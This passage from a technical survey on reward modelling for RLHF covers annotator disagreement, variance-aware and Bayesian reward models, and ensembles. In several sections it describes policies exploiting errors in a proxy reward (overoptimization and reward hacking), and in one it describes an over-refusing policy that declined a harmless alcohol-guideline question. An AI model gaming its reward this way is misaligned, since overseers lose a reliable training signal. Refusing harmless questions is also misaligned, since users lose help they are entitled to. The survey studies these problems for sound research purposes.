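Gooding and Mansoor explain this by the difference in quality between the summaries. In a 22–0 comparison, one summary was incoherent, so the reward model learned only something obvious from the label. In an 11–11 comparison, the summaries were about equally good, so any label was close to random. This supports giving low-agreement pairs less weight but not removing them. The evidence is thin because the study covers one task with small training sets, ROUGE is a crude measure, and the random sample closely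 resembled the mix. The study also varied the reward model's data, not the optimization pressure on each prompt.

### Noise, information and the response to each

Researchers have long argued over whether disagreement between annotators is noise that hides a correct label or information about how people differ. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that it depends on the task. Counting how often "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so any other count is a mistake. Deciding whether a sentence is sexist draws on the annotator's own experience, and reasonable people will differ. Image classification falls in between, because guidelines settle most cases but some images remain ambiguous. A preference dataset contains all of these kinds of judgment, sometimes within one comparison.

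Both views assume that annotators have preferences to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations scored on a 100-point scale, when the same person scored near-identical material twice, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36% for similar prompts.

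These causes call for different treatment, and weaker optimization pressure is only one option.

Relabeling makes sense when the instructions were vague or the annotators made mistakes. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers judging Reddit summaries agreed 65% to 80% of the time at first and about 95% after discussing the comparisons, although some of that gain may be conformity. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rewrote the instructions for a political-science labeling task, and agreement among three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For preference data, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that mixing opposite preferences taught reward models to rely on superficial cues such as formatting, and that stating the criterion for each pair helped avoid this. But strict rules can also lead coders to agree on the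 wrong labels. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose coders agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

**Down-weighting** makes sense when the responses are nearly equal or the annotators have no real preference. The greeting above is a good candidate. Even here the choice matters, because inconsistent annotators aren't a random group. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

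Soft labels are worth keeping when annotators have stable tastes that differ. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and found that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Soft labels can also train models that predict variance, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), and some variants of DPO use agreement directly.

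The model should ask the user when the prompt leaves out something that matters. This is the case for about a fifth of the pairs that annotators disagree on, and changing the weight on the reward can't supply the missing detail. The reward also has to favor asking, which it may not do if it comes from an AI judge, a language model that grades responses. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge gave an average score of 6.9 out of 10 to clarifying questions and 8.5 to responses that covered several readings of the prompt.

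When annotators disagree about values or taste and the user's own view is unknown, the model should offer several answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) lists three versions of this. An "Overton" response sets out the range of reasonable views, a steerable policy adopts the view a user asks for, and a distributional policy varies its answers to match the spread of opinion in a population. Only the distributional version depends directly on weak optimization pressure, because strong pressure makes the policy give the majority answer almost every time, even when opinion is split 62–38.

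### What three votes can show

Suppose a team knows that its splits come from stable differences in taste and wants to lower the pressure in proportion. It still has to measure the split on each prompt. If 70% of all suitable annotators would choose response A, three annotators drawn at random will be unanimous with probability

0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37.

The contested prompt appears to have a consensus more than a third of the time. In 22% of draws, at least two of the three annotators choose B, so the majority label favors the wrong response.

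One common measure of agreement is the share of annotator pairs who made the same choice. Its true value here is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but three votes can only give 1 (for 3–0) or 1/3 (for 2–1). The average over many such prompts is still correct, because 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 1/3 = 0.58. Three votes per prompt can therefore be enough to measure agreement across a large dataset while providing little information about any one prompt.

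These errors matter when they affect training. Suppose annotators would split 70–30 on half the prompts in a dataset and 95–5 on the other half, and a team halves the optimization pressure wherever three votes are not unanimous. The team will miss 37% of the contested prompts and wrongly reduce the pressure on 14% of the near-consensus ones. With ten annotators and a threshold of two dissenters, those rates would fall to 15% and 9%, but labeling would cost more than three times as much.

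*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of responses. The two experts disagreed on 50% of items. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha interprets this as a difference between the groups, but chance could also produce it. If all annotators came from a single population that split 80–20 on every prompt, two randomly drawn pairs of annotators who were each unanimous would still contradict each other 11% of the time.

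Three votes also can't show whether 70% of people always choose A or each person chooses A 70% of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because they would repeat their choice every time in the first and 58% of the time in the second. Few preference datasets include repeated questions to the same person.

### Substitutes for more votes

Agreement isn't the only possible sign of a strong preference. An annotator can say how strong it is, or reveal it by answering quickly. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compared these signals on MultiPref. Their method ranks a group of comparisons by the chosen signal and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to comparisons higher in the ranking. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ and s₂, where the signal says the first preference is stronger, the model's probability for that ranking is

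e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator stands for a dummy comparison with a gap of zero. Both real comparisons should rank above it. Gaps of 2 and 1 give the ranking a probability of 49%, while two equal gaps of 1.5 give it 37%, so training favors the unequal gaps. The method uses only the order of the signal, so it can rank each annotator's response times separately and avoid confusing a slow reader with an uncertain one.

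Training with agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over standard training. Using their stated strength of preference added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time did poorly, perhaps because it included the time MultiPref's annotators spent writing required justifications. The gain from agreement doesn't contradict the vote-sampling arithmetic, because a reward model averages over thousands of noisy agreement scores, whereas a rule that sets the pressure for each prompt uses each noisy score directly. Agreement is also the most expensive of these signals to collect, since it requires several annotators for each pair.

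A cheaper option is to predict the split from the text. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked language models what share of annotators would give a particular label, using five datasets that included HelpSteer2. In 95% of matched comparisons, asking for a percentage tracked human variance better than sampling ten answers and counting them. On items that strongly divided people, models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers predicted the split better than ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons, though step-by-step reasoning helped the ordinary models. Training that rewards a single right answer may make a model worse at identifying questions that don't have one. *Beyond Consensus* describes attempts to simulate annotators with language models as methodologically limited.

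Disagreement among several AI models looks more promising, at least for classification. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and three human coders label texts from 14 political-science studies. They measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models giving the label 1. In the studies with more reliable coders, this averaged 0.075 on texts where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. The higher figure is about the value for an 11–2 vote among the models. The less reliable studies showed nearly the same contrast. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found a similar pattern within individual models, which answered "unknown" more often when three human annotators disagreed.

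The results for preferences are weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of divided MultiPref pairs and 73% of high-agreement pairs, so whether it picked one was almost no guide to whether people agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57% and 65%. The three judges that Jha tested chose differently on 24% to 45% of items when the two responses swapped places, so a team that ignored order would count some of these reversals as human disagreement.

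*LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found that adding AI judges does not necessarily add independent measurements. If eight judges make errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of about 1.8 independent judges. Because their errors are correlated, the judges could agree about a wedding toast even when the guests are divided over it.

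### When the reference policy decides

Even with a perfect measure of disagreement, damping would preserve the reference policy's habits, as in the teasing-toast example. This matters more when a model must either comply with a doubtful request or refuse it.

Annotators disagreed about refusing some MultiPref prompts, including a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. If they favored refusing this request 60–40, the reward model learned that split exactly, and β were 0.1, the final refusal rate would still depend on the starting rate and on whether the team damped the reward.

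| Reference policy refuses | After ordinary training | After dividing the reward by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 87% | 23% |
| 90% of the time | 99.8% | 96% |

Two developers who damp the same votes by the same factor could therefore release models that behave in opposite ways, and neither result would represent the 40% or the 60%. Disagreement over refusals is also common enough to matter. A fifth of MultiPref's divided pairs involve two different refusals, and another 16% involve safety concerns.

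The best reply is that full pressure isn't neutral either. In the table, it turns a narrow majority into a refusal rate of 87% or more, and that majority may depend on which annotators the developer hired. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more broadly that combining people's judgments determines which interpretations a model can learn from, and cites work that treats this as a normative choice. Replacing the annotators with an AI judge would introduce another preference. On divided pairs where one response complied and the other refused, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

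A developer who damps the reward is thus trusting the reference policy more than a disputed vote. That is reasonable if the developer wrote a refusal policy, trained the reference policy to follow it, and has only three votes on the other side. It is much harder to defend if the reference policy's refusals are a by-product of pretraining text. A damped reward won't correct a bad starting point, so for requests like the video game, a developer would do better to decide on the intended behavior first and then measure the refusal rate before and after training.

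## Reward models that predict their own noise

Nobody can collect dozens of votes on each of the tens of thousands of prompts in a training run, so several research groups have built reward models that predict how much opinions vary as well as the average opinion. For each response, such a model outputs a mean reward and a variance, usually through two small output layers on the same language model. The variance output takes only a few lines of code to add, but it is harder to interpret because comparisons between responses contain little information about it.

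### Thurstone's formula and hidden context

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone modeled a comparison as a contest between two fluctuating impressions. Each item has an average merit, the impression it makes varies around that average along a normal curve, and people pick whichever item impresses them more at the time. For responses with mean rewards r₁ and r₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formula is

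P(y₁ preferred) = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the better response wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it wins 68% of the time. A Gaussian reward model, which uses this formula, can therefore represent a split vote as a large gap between noisy rewards. The Bradley-Terry model can only shrink the gap.

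Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced models of this kind for language-model training. They were concerned with hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In one of their examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. If this information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and nothing to the rest, its average value is 2. Other advice that is worth 1 to everyone has a lower average value, but 80% of users would prefer it.

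Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each one wins. A Gaussian reward model would still give the grant information the lower mean, because in Thurstone's formula the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the votes. A more flexible distribution could represent a minority with strong feelings, but the votes would be the same if the information were worth only 2 to low-income users.

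To test their method, the researchers used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model, which predicts a variance for each response, had no information about which instruction applied, yet it predicted higher variance where the two aims conflicted. When the researchers penalized responses for their variance, the reward model preferred jailbroken responses, which are answers a user has tricked a model into giving to harmful requests, much less often. This result covers only the reward model's preferences and doesn't show how a policy trained on them would behave.

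### Comparisons leave the scale open

Suppose two responses have mean rewards of 3 and 2 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The response with the higher mean wins with probability Φ(1/√5), or 67%. Doubling all four numbers gives Φ(2/√20), which is also 67%, so no number of votes can distinguish the two cases. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Rescaling Bradley-Terry rewards does change the probabilities, because the formula fixes the noise.

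The unknown scale matters once a team penalizes variance. Subtracting a quarter of the variance from each mean gives scores of 2 and 1.75 in the original case but 2 and 3 after the doubling, so the order reverses even though the votes are the same. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is safer because means and standard deviations double together, which keeps the order the same.

The unknown factor can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Khorasani and colleagues make this point about models with a noise scale q(x) for each prompt. A single unknown factor for the whole dataset would be manageable. Thurstone's original model had one, and *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets the model's standard deviation to 1 because merit has no natural unit. In preference training,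 adjusting β would compensate for this choice.

Suppose annotators split 73–27 on a question about necklaces and again on a wedding toast. A reward gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1 fit both prompts. A gap of 10 and a noise scale of 10 would fit the toast equally well, so the votes can't determine which pair is right. If the reward model learned the first pair for the necklaces and the second for the toast, training on the rewards alone with β = 0.1 would raise the log-odds of the preferred response by 10 for the necklaces and by 100 for the toast.

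Preference data constrain a reward model even less when it predicts a separate variance for each response. If 84% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the gap between their mean rewards could be 5 with standard deviations of 3 and 4, or 1 with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The standard deviations could also be swapped, which would change which response a variance penalty hurts more. A neural network can't set these numbers independently for every prompt because its weights are shared, so training will arrive at particular values, but these depend partly on the architecture and starting weights as well as on annotators' judgments.

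*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) extends the problem to annotators who are only partly attentive. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward gap times a level of attention, plus a default unrelated to the reward, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. With full attention, log-odds of 1 could come from a gap of 1 and no default, or from a gap of −1 and a default of 2. In the second case, annotators usually pick the worse response. With suitable defaults, any set of rewards fits any set of choice probabilities, so neither a larger reward model nor more votes of the same kind would help identify the true rewards.

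### Two quality bars for each response

Fixing the scale requires information that comparisons don't provide. Known reward margins are one source. Fang and colleagues instead ask two questions about each response on its own: is it above a low quality bar τ₁, and is it above a higher bar τ₂? They call the answers anchors. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of clearing the two bars, then

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s).

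These are two equations in two unknowns. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

With bars at −1 and 1, a response that clears the low bar 98% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If it cleared the low bar only 84% of the time, its mean would still be 1 but its standard deviation would be 2. Doubling both the original mean and standard deviation would raise its chance of clearing the high bar from 50% to 69%, so the anchors can detect this change even though comparisons cannot.

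In training, each response falls below both bars, between them or above both, and the model gives these outcomes probabilities of 1 − q₁, q₁ − q₂ and q₂. The anchor loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed outcome. For a response with a mean and standard deviation of 1, it is 0.69 if the response is above both bars and 3.78 if it is below both. The full objective is

preference loss + λ · anchor loss,

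where the preference loss compares Thurstone's probability with the annotators' vote shares, and λ was 0.1 in the main experiments. Bars that are too close together give nearly the same answer twice, and extreme bars give the same answer for almost every response. Fang and colleagues put theirs at the 25th and 75th percentiles of quality.

The anchor labels in these experiments came from models, not people. One set came from the 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model. Two more came from DeepSeek language models that rated each response on six qualities, including factual correctness and conciseness.

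This departs from the theory, which assumes that the anchors and the human preferences reflect the same fluctuating reward. If a judge always gives a response the same score, its labels don't directly show how much people vary. They can still set a scale for the mean rewards, and the vote shares then determine the noise relative to that scale. But the scale comes from the judge, so if it gives similar scores to two toasts that readers consider far apart, the reward model will underestimate both the gap and the noise.

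The method worked when its assumptions held. In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the anchored model recovered both. It outperformed the plain Gaussian model even when Fang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

### What the anchors improved

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on pairs with several votes each. They used about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from its successor HelpSteer3, and 40,000 from PersonalLLM, where the "votes" come from ten reward models. They discarded pairs with evenly split votes, so some of the most contested cases are missing.

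The table shows how often reward models built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose the better response on RewardBench, a standard test.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Gaussian | Gaussian, Skywork anchors | Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
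| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Predicting a variance without anchors lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets. Skywork anchors gave the best result on all four, although the margin on PersonalLLM was tiny. With an 8-billion-parameter model, these anchors raised the Gaussian model's accuracy from 78.3% to 82.9% on MultiPref but made almost no difference on HelpSteer2, where accuracy was already 88.2%.

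These gains may have little to do with variance. The Skywork model that supplied the labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so the anchored models were learning from a much better reward model, while none of the baselines received its labels. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same anchors would be a fairer comparison. Imitation can't explain all of the gains, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83.1%, while Flash itself scores only 81.7%. But on PPE-P, a second test based on human preferences, the gains were smaller and less consistent. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 58.2% with the Flash anchors and 59.3% as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

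The two outputs provide better evidence that the anchors help separate reward from noise. In the plain Gaussian model, the predicted mean r and standard deviation s were strongly correlated, and anchors weakened the correlation. If s is nearly a linear function of r, subtracting a multiple of s mostly just rescales r, so s is of little use. Some of the correlation could be real, though, and these datasets contain no true standard deviations to check against.

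Fang and colleagues then tested whether the reward models could guide a policy. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref and used a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the anchored models beat all the baselines for N up to 64. Ranking responses by a lower quantile of the predicted reward distribution worked even better. The 10th percentile is r − 1.28s, so a response with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.44, while one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 1.36.

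The differences were larger when they trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The gold reward stayed high under the anchored models but fell quickly under the plain Gaussian model and under the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, although both of these had done about as well as the vote-share model in best-of-N selection. Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy exploiting errors in the proxy reward.

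The scale of the rewards could be another cause. The PPO settings list a single KL coefficient of 0.02, which lets the policy move further from the reference policy when reward gaps are larger. Majority labels enlarge those gaps, and a plain Gaussian model's gaps can be almost any size. Comparing the policies at equal divergence from the reference would show how much of the damage came from stronger pressure and how much from worse rankings. Fang and colleagues describe the quantile scores only for best-of-N, so the PPO result seems to reflect better mean rewards rather than weaker pressure where the noise was high.

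### Overlap as a measure of uncertainty

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn a mean and variance for each response from comparisons alone. Their model, PURM, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to rewards drawn from two normal distributions and averages the result:

P(y₁ preferred) = average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean r₁ − r₂ and variance s₁² + s₂².

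Because σ includes fixed noise, doubling everything now changes the probability. But a larger variance can still almost cancel the effect of a larger gap. A gap of 2 with a variance of 3.8 on each response gives nearly the same probability, 73%, as a gap of 1 with no variance. During training, the variance falls on pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and rises on pairs that it gets wrong, so it reflects how poorly the model predicts the labels, whatever the cause.

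Sun and colleagues measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of many other responses, rather than using the variance directly. Their measure is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. For two distributions with means r₁ and r₂ and the same standard deviation s, it equals exp(−(r₁ − r₂)²/(8s²)). Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number doesn't change the coefficient, which helps when the scale is uncertain. During policy training, they subtract ten times the average overlap from the mean reward.

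The overlap is an odd guide to reliability because most of the other responses answer other prompts, and reward levels aren't comparable between prompts. The penalty also shrinks as a score becomes more extreme. Suppose typical responses have a mean of 0, two unusual ones have means of 2 and 6, and all the standard deviations are 1. The unusual responses' overlaps with a typical response are 0.61 and 0.01, so the penalty widens the gap between them from 4 to about 10. This increases the pressure toward very high scores, where overoptimization is most likely.

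PURM nevertheless did well in PPO. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. With PURM, the policy's win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps, compared with 49.1% after 640 steps with a standard reward model. Using the lowest score from an ensemble of five reward models gave a peak of 50.3% after 896 steps. The policy trained with the standard reward model also refused to answer "How much alcohol can I drink per day?", while the PURM policy gave guidelines.

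Without the penalty, PURM performed about as well as a standard reward model, so the penalty itself seems to have produced the gain. Penalizing the standard deviation worked less well than penalizing overlap. A penalty five times as large kept the policy from learning a stable strategy.

Sun and colleagues also tested PURM's uncertainty estimates by reversing varying shares of the training labels. Average uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as expected, because consistently reversed labels are easy to learn. This shows that PURM can detect noise spread evenly over a dataset. Setting the pressure on each prompt, however, requires knowing which prompts are noisy. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested on this task did only modestly better than chance.

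### Learning variance from ratings

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the scale problem by learning from ratings. Its model, URM, predicts a mean and variance for each response attribute scored in HelpSteer2, such as helpfulness and coherence. If annotators use the rating scale consistently, one point means the same thing on every prompt, so there is no unknown scale factor. Each response has its own total variance, which is the sum of its attribute variances.

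One version of URM draws a score from the predicted distribution, which has mean r and standard deviation s, and minimizes its squared distance from the actual rating R. The average loss is (r − R)² + s², so training always pushes s down, in practice to around 0.01. Maximum likelihood keeps the variance at a reasonable size because it penalizes a model for being confidently wrong. But the squared-error version ranked responses better, scoring 92.9% on RewardBench against 91.7% with one starting model and 89.9% against 87.6% with another. Lou and colleagues accepted the lower accuracy and used maximum likelihood wherever they needed the uncertainty.

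URM was tested on unfamiliar material using multiplication problems such as 713 × 4104, each paired with an answer, and it predicted much larger variances for these than for ordinary conversation. However, the three example answers in the paper are all correct. The high variance meant that the reward model couldn't judge them, and a penalty for variance would have discouraged the policy from giving these correct answers.

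Two of their experiments used this uncertainty to train a policy. In the first, they repeatedly sampled responses to 8,000 prompts, had URM rank them and applied DPO to the resulting pairs. Training on every pair gave poor results and could make the policy worse. Keeping only the half with the lowest uncertainty produced a better policy than a reward model that closely matched the starting policy did. The filter removes all optimization pressure from the discarded pairs, so this is among the more direct tests of reducing that pressure where the reward is uncertain. A random half would have been a useful control, since training on fewer pairs also limits how far the policy moves.

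In the second experiment, Lou and colleagues ran PPO and penalized any response whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the policy beat its starting model in 60.2% of comparisons. With the penalty, it did significantly better at all three thresholds they tried. The most permissive threshold worked best, and they suggest that stricter ones left too few acceptable responses to learn from.

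### Noise that belongs to the annotator

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, attach the noise to the person making the comparison. Each annotator has a reliability ρ, which depends on characteristics such as age and familiarity with language models, and

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(ρ · (r₁ − r₂)).

A high ρ means the annotator usually picks the response with the higher reward, and a negative ρ means they usually pick the one with the lower reward. Doubling every ρ and halving every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so Liu and colleagues fix the weight of one characteristic in advance to set the scale.

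Estimating how reliable different annotators are is easier than estimating the noise on each prompt, because different annotators judge the same responses. If one group prefers a response 88% of the time and another prefers it 73% of the time, their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first group is twice as reliable whatever the reward gap is. Two prompts don't share responses, so comparing their votes doesn't give their relative noise in the same way.

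Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries. People who were somewhat familiar with language models had higher estimated reliability, as did people aged 55 to 64. Fluency in English made almost no difference. The paper calls ρ "rationality," but the model assumes everyone shares a single reward function. A group with consistent but unusual tastes would therefore get a low or negative ρ, which could be mistaken for carelessness.

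The model also gives each reward a confidence interval that reflects the limited number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues used these intervals for pessimistic best-of-N, which selects the response with the highest lower bound. They sampled up to 128 responses to each of 805 prompts and scored the selected responses with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model.

| Answers per prompt | Gold reward, ordinary best-of-N | Gold reward, pessimistic best-of-N |
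|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism helped at every size, by between 0.7% and 2.2%, but it barely reduced overoptimization. Between 40 and 128 answers, the gold reward fell by 50.5 points with ordinary selection and 50.1 with pessimistic selection. The intervals account for random error in a linear reward function, but not for the possibility that the function is wrong about the unusual answers that score highest. Detecting that kind of error requires other methods, such as comparing several reward models.

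### Restoring a discount that separation removes

PURM, URM and the Gaussian models assign variance to responses, while Liu and colleagues assign it to annotators. A team could set the optimization pressure for a whole prompt by averaging the predicted variances of responses sampled for it. The team would also have to check which reward it was scaling, because a model that separates the mean from the noise no longer discounts split votes.

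On the earlier pair of prompts, standard training at β = 0.1 raises the log-odds of the better response by 20 on the prompt with 88% agreement and by 5 on the prompt with 62%. A perfect anchored model would recover the true reward gap of 2 on both prompts and attribute the extra disagreement on the second to noise. PPO on its mean rewards would then raise the log-odds by 20 on both, putting four times as much pressure on the 62% prompt as standard training does.

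Dividing each gap by the predicted noise would restore the discount, but comparisons already determine the resulting ratio, (r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²), without any anchors. A team that only wants less pressure on contested prompts therefore has little reason to estimate the mean and the noise separately. It could train an ordinary reward model on vote shares and focus on making it generalize to new prompts.

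Separate estimates are more useful for deciding what kind of answer to give. If half the readers strongly prefer one toast and half strongly prefer the other, a chatbot should perhaps offer both, but if they split evenly because they are indifferent, either would do. Ratings of each toast from several readers could distinguish these cases, but an AI judge that gives each toast one fixed score can't.

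## Measuring what the reward model does not know

A reward model's noise output describes how much people's judgments vary, but not how wrong the model's score may be on an unfamiliar prompt such as the ferry notice in Faroese. Researchers usually estimate this epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the score differs across reward models that fit the training comparisons about equally well.

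### Methods and their costs

The most direct method is an ensemble. A team trains K reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and takes the standard deviation of their scores for a response:

u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ),

where r̄ is the average score. This takes K times as much training, memory and scoring time as a single reward model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024, since revised), estimate that ten separate 2-billion-parameter reward models would fill about 90 gigabytes.

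Most teams therefore share one language model among the members and vary only a small part of it. Banerjee and colleagues put ten output layers, or heads, on a single language model, and the whole ensemble took up about 9.3 gigabytes. Training the heads added 7 hours to the 51 hours they had spent on the first reward model. Another option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. These added matrices, called adapters, often contain less than 1% as many parameters as the original model. Adapters change how the language model processes the text, so they can differ more than heads can, but each one needs its own pass through the model. Dropout uses a single trained model and, for each score, randomly switches off some of the features before the final layer.

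A Bayesian last layer doesn't need several scores. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, z, that the language model computes for a response. *RewardUQ* uses the formula

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, and λ sets how strongly the method assumes in advance that the weights are small. The full formula also gives close comparisons more weight. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and 99 training pairs whose responses differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so one unit of the first feature gives an uncertainty of 0.1 and one unit of the second gives 1. After inverting H once, a team needs about d² operations per response, far fewer than a pass through the language model.

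*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to the weights of a LoRA adapter. The variance becomes gᵀCg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights and C is their estimated covariance. This requires computing g for every response.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a response lies from the training data as b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where e is the response's final-layer embedding and b sets the width of the confidence interval. M resembles H, but it sums over the embedding of each response instead of the difference within each pair. A feature that both responses in every pair share, such as being written in English, therefore adds to M but not to H, although the comparisons contain no information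 about its effect on the reward. This means M measures whether a response looks familiar rather than how well the comparisons determine its score, as H does. The calculation again takes about d² operations per response, but the team also needs the reward model's training data, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Ensembles that share a mistake

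In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles against a gold reward model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They optimized either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a multiple of the variance, using clean labels and labels with 25% noise. In both conditions, both objectives nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N selection and improved performance by up to 70%. In PPO, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

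Random label noise is a favorable test, though, because it has no pattern for the reward models to learn, while human errors often do. If annotators prefer longer explanations of a mortgage, every member of an ensemble will learn to overrate length, and the members will agree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported this kind of failure in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles reduced overoptimization, especially when the members started from language models pretrained with different seeds, but some errors remained because all the members made them.

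An example shows why adding more members doesn't help. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with variance 4 and an individual part with variance 1. The variance across members' scores will be about 1, however many members there are. Averaging five members cuts the variance of the individual part to 0.2, leaving a total error variance of 4.2. An uncertainty penalty based on the spread of scores would miss the shared part, which is nearly all of the error.

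Gleave and Irving reported a related problem in 2022. They trained an ensemble of reward models, each on a different random resample of the data, and found that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label next worked no better than choosing at random. They attributed this partly to starting every reward model from the same language model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites such results as evidence that different seeds, or even different models, don't guarantee different errors on the responses that optimization reaches.

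### Penalizing uncertain rewards

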